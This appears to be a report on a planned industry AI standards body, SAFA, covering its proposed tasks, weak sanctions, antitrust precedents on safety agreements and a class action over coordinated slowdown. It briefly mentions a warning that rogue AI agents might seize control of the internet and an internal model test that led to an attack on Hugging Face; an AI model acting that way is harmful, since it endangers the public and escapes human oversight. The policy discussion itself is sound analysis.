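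The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the companies' talks in September. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that work on a standards body was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. One news aggregator has reported a formal launch, but the other reports describe only preparations.

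### What the authority would do

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four tasks for SAFA:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define what developers' voluntary safety promises require in practice
- set qualifications for independent auditors

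The third task would fill a gap that the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex exposed, when nobody had the authority to settle what OpenAI's safety framework required. SAFA could decide what such frameworks require before a company has a commercial reason to prefer one reading.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some, but part of the group thinks CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. If SAFA ran its own tests, its founders would be paying to test their own products and, eventually, their competitors'.

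The people who run SAFA will therefore matter a lot. The group has considered Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who advised President Biden on science, for chief executive. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Christiano's two roles could give him a conflict of interest whenever SAFA judged OpenAI or divided work with CAISI. 李 adds that the group had not yet formally approached some of the people on its lists.

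Membership is also undecided. SAFA would set the thresholds for which models need evaluation. The planners expect the first round to leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

The largest gap concerns penalties. Stan notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. It could publish a breach, refuse to certify a model or expel a member, but none of these would stop a developer from selling its products. Unlike brokerages, which must belong to FINRA, developers would have no legal duty to join SAFA.

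A certificate can still matter if customers insist on one. Suppose a developer gains $500 million by skipping a test and releasing a model early. If losing its certificate would cost it $100 million in sales, it will skip the test even if SAFA is certain to find out. But if large customers refuse uncertified models and the loss is $2 billion, a chance of being caught above one in four is enough to deter it. Airlines made the aviation audit valuable in this way by preferring registered partners.

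### How other agreements treat a defector

The industry already has a body for safety work, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Other developers joined later. A member can leave and still sell its models, so even expulsion would do little more than embarrass it and end its access to joint work.

The White House accord of 29 September has more prominent signatories but no legal force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and called it "morally binding". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that ignored it might lose favour with an administration that buys AI and controls chip exports, and that could hurt the company more than a fine. But the penalty would depend on Trump's judgement. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI,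 SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that earlier in September he had dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX".

An exchange for incident reports, such as the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, has a more natural sanction, since it could stop sending reports to a company that contributes none. This would matter to a company that wants to learn from others' accidents, but a company with a lot to hide may value its secrecy more. Excluding such a company would also leave the other members knowing even less about what goes wrong there.

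An international appeal like the Paris call of November 2026 can embarrass a signatory that ignores it, but governments would have to turn it into law before anyone could fine a company for a breach. Australia's plan for binding rules would change incentives more, because a developer that wanted Australian customers could not avoid a penalty by declining to join.

### The companies outside the plan

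SAFA's three founders received the three highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. SAFA is therefore less likely than Responsible Care to end up shielding careless members, but it may have no influence over the developers that most need restraining.

Meta opposed the plan from early on. Zuckerberg reportedly phoned Trump in the summer to advise against a standards body, according to Scripps News. In September, ETV Bharat reported that he had implied the industry did not need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can be trusted to stop when its own model looks dangerous. This works only if each company recognises the danger and is willing to lose ground to its rivals.

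Huang has also questioned the need for more AI regulation. Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies that would slow down, so it could lose sales if they did. Meta and Nvidia both have commercial reasons to object, but that does not make their objections wrong. Both signed the White House accord, which suggests that they object less to committing to precautions than to letting a new body enforce them.

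Elon Musk publicly agreed with Anthropic's call for a slower pace, which was enough to make his AI company, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), a defendant in the antitrust case. However, the reports name only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as SAFA's planners.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He warned that large groups of rogue agents might seize control of the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate on the same aim. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

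Embedded evaluators could detect breaches that rivals cannot, including breaches during internal tests such as the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Like the engineers who exposed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom, they would see how staff work daily, and they would need somewhere to report a danger that managers ignored. They would be less free to report it if the company chose them, paid them and could remove them.

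This first step also raises few antitrust problems, because each developer can admit evaluators without asking its rivals to do the same. Coordinating the pace is much riskier. Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the discussions, and asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman replied that OpenAI could begin giving the public confidence in its safety without waiting for an exemption or new legislation.

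In the statement they signed in July, employees had described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the American government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). As in Han and colleagues' race model, a developer that slows down alone risks losing the prize, so it wants some assurance about its rivals first, but antitrust law makes that assurance difficult to provide.

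### How antitrust law treats a safety agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court usually works through three steps.

1. **Finding an agreement.** A company that delays its own model has not agreed to anything, even if a rival then does the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint because it showed little more than telephone companies behaving alike. But companies can reach an agreement without signing a contract, and a court can infer one from their messages, meetings and public statements.
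2. **Deciding whether the agreement is illegal in itself.** Courts condemn some kinds of agreement without asking whether they did any harm or good in the particular case. These include fixing prices, limiting output and some group boycotts.
3. **Weighing the effects.** For most other agreements, courts apply the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that they could have achieved the same benefit with a milder restriction.

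Limits on output belong in the second group because they tend to make competitors richer at their customers' expense. Suppose four bakeries each sell 100 loaves a day at $1. If they agree to bake only 80 each and the shortage raises the price to $1.40, each takes in $112 instead of $100 and spends less on flour, while customers pay more for less bread. Similarly, developers that agreed to release models later might charge the same subscription while spending less on improving the product.

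A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with another business. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. Their guild inspected shops, held hearings and fined members that broke the rules, which is much of what a peer-sanction scheme needs. The designers believed that copying was wrong, but the Supreme Court held that this did not make their boycott lawful.

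Courts have since become more tolerant of associations that discipline their members. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) concerned a buying cooperative that had expelled a shop without a hearing. The Supreme Court decided that judges should weigh the effects of such an expulsion unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that companies need to compete. Frontier developers could easily fall within that exception if they withheld advanced chips or access to a leading model.

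#### Why safety is a weak defence

The most important precedent for AI is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would push engineers into cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

The Supreme Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so a group of competitors could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. It called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court did not decide whether bidding makes buildings less safe. Engineers who thought bidding was too dangerous had to persuade Congress to change the law.

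The argument for agreeing to slow AI because racing is dangerous looks a lot like the engineers' argument. A shared method for measuring whether models help people make weapons looks different because it lets customers compare products, which courts count as a benefit to competition. The Supreme Court accepted that professional rules can sometimes promote competition. Developers therefore have a better defence when they agree on how to test a model than when they agree on when to release it.

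Courts have occasionally given some weight to wider social benefits. In 1993 a federal appeals court let the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue that an agreement among universities on financial aid widened access to education. But the universities were non-profits, and their agreement could also increase students' choices, so profit-making developers would be unwise to rely on that case.

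#### What a waiver or a new law could do

The Justice Department can tell companies in a *business review letter* that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but customers or states could still sue. Congress would have to authorize a waiver that protected the companies from all of these challenges.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 could help SAFA a little. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to an eligible organisation's work on standards, and an organisation that notifies the government in advance does not have to pay triple damages. To be eligible, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A body run by three leading developers might not qualify, and the Act does not protect the companies that take part in an eligible organisation.

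The Defense Production Act goes further by allowing the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and giving participants a defence against antitrust claims when they follow the agreed plan. But the government would have to supervise the process, and the White House has so far preferred that the industry act first.

Congress could also pass an AI safety law protecting companies that share evidence of danger in good faith, while leaving them liable for discussing prices or dividing up customers. It gave hospital reviewers similar conditional immunity in 1986, two years before the Supreme Court decided *Patrick v. Burget*. An agreed limit on the speed of development directly restrains competition, so Congress would have to authorise it clearly in order to protect it.

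### Three sanctions under the law

Publishing a finding is the safest sanction under antitrust law. If OpenAI tests a rival's public model and reports accurately that it is easy to misuse, it has acted alone, so there is no agreement to challenge. SAFA could also publish results fairly safely if it used the same tests for everyone.

The danger is that a competitor may influence the finding. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive at a leading maker of boiler safety devices sat on a committee that interpreted the society's safety code. He helped write a question about a rival's device, and the committee's chairman replied with a letter implying that the device was unsafe. The executive's company then used the letter to win customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing from the scheme. SAFA would therefore be safer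 if employees of competing developers had no part in judging particular models.

**Refusing membership** becomes legally riskier as membership becomes more valuable. A company could compete without joining SAFA if it only held meetings, but if most large customers demanded its certificate, exclusion could ruin a developer, and a court would look closely at the reasons. *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) began when a gas association denied its seal of approval to a burner and gas companies refused to supply fuel for burners without the seal. The manufacturer claimed that its competitors had influenced the tests. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because the companies had allegedly combined to keep a product off the market.

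SAFA would have the best chance of defending a refusal if it published its criteria, applied them equally, and gave the company a hearing and an appeal to people who did not work for its rivals.

Cutting off computing power or model access would hurt a defector most, but it would also carry the greatest legal risk. A single cloud company can generally choose its customers, though a dominant company has less freedom. If several competing suppliers agreed to refuse the same developer, a court might well treat this as an illegal boycott. Google would be especially exposed because it sells computing power and also competes with developers that need it.

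*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) suggests what might make such a sanction lawful. The exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer, and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court would normally have condemned this as a boycott, but Congress had passed a law requiring stock exchanges to regulate themselves. The Court held that the exchange might have been able to justify the order under that law if it had given Silver notice and a hearing. It had given him neither, so it was liable. AI developers do not yet have a similar law to rely on.

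The law therefore gets stricter as the sanction gets stronger. In Han and colleagues' model, sanctions work by slowing an unsafe developer, and withholding computing power would do that far more reliably than a critical report. SAFA could reduce the legal risk by publishing a register and leaving each cloud company, insurer and customer to decide alone how to treat unregistered developers, but it could not then guarantee that any of them would act.

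### The class action

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as users in Florida and California.

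The plaintiffs argue that the companies made most of their agreement in public. Amodei proposed a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed the same day. The plaintiffs say the coordination began with the employees' statement in July. They claim that slower progress will make their subscriptions less valuable, and that rivals are not allowed to decide among themselves that "competition is too dangerous". This second claim closely resembles the reasoning in the engineers' case.

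The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to slow down. According to Huamani, they do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and Fortune adds that they also accept companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements control its safety, so both sides consider the technology dangerous but disagree about who should restrain it.

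The public replies are the plaintiffs' best evidence, but they may not prove an agreement. An executive can praise an essay without promising to delay anything, and Amodei's request for a waiver suggests he did not think the companies were free to coordinate yet. The July statement is even weaker evidence, because it asked the government to act, and antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to government.

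The plaintiffs also need to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. OpenAI and Anthropic each independently paused some training in the summer, before the essay. The plaintiffs will have difficulty separating the effect of those pauses from that of any later agreement, or putting a price on a model that subscribers would have received sooner.

SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and invoke arbitration, a private procedure that usually replaces a trial. On 27 October, the plaintiffs asked the judge to refuse (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge denied the company's attempt to separate itself, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), published on 16 November. That ruling was procedural and did not decide whether any of the companies had broken the law.

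Arbitration would matter because each subscriber's loss is small. If a subscription costs $20 a month and a slower pace makes it 5 per cent less valuable, each subscriber loses $12 a year, or $36 after the court triples the damages. Hardly anyone would start a separate arbitration for $36, but a class of 10 million people could claim $360 million. A company deciding whether to join a safety agreement has to account for that risk, even if it expects to win.

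### Protecting the public or the leading companies

A slower race could suit the companies already ahead. They would face less pressure to spend money on new models, and a rule that fixed everyone's pace would preserve their lead. A costly certification test would also favour them. If certification cost $5 million, that would be about 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company earning $40 billion a year, but 10 per cent for a start-up earning $50 million.

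李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA will become a barrier to entry and leave developers of open models without a say in its standards. Once an open model is public, its developer cannot control every copy, so a standard that required developers to monitor their models constantly could exclude open models altogether. Excluding a model might be right if it would be dangerous no matter who used it. But companies that sell closed models would profit from the exclusion, so they should not make that decision alone.

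Companies can also win votes in a standards body by bringing the most supporters. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies wanted to keep plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, out of an influential electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association responsible for the code and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to approve plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to exempt Allied Tube from antitrust law, and said private standards can help competition when experts judge products on their merits and the procedures keep out biased interests.

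Critics abroad suspect that the rules will favour American companies. According to Tom's Hardware, China Daily compared the proposal to a club that writes its rules before it reveals who is invited. Tom's Hardware adds that Amodei openly expressed a wish in his essay to widen America's lead over China. A Chinese developer that sees safety rules as a way to hold it back has little reason to adopt them, whatever it thinks of the risk.

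The case for coordination is that individual restraint has proved fragile. Anthropic and several other developers have already weakened or dropped their promises to pause. If each company decides for itself, as the plaintiffs prefer, a careful developer must choose between falling behind and lowering its standards. If a careless release could harm people everywhere, the public may lose much more from this arrangement than subscribers lose from a delay.

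SAFA could partly address both concerns by keeping its safety rules separate from the competition between companies. It could require the same tests of any model above a certain level of ability, have independent judges decide which models pass, and charge small developers less. A newcomer could then overtake the founders if its model was safe. A common limit on how fast companies may improve their models is much harder to defend, because it would hold back careful and careless companies alike.

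The government has made the legal problem harder by asking the companies to agree first. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the companies had no consensus on standards and should meet immediately to work some out with the government. Having officials at such a meeting would not in itself make an agreement lawful. If the companies agreed to enforce a slower pace, they would still need Congress to authorise it, and customers could sue them in the meantime.
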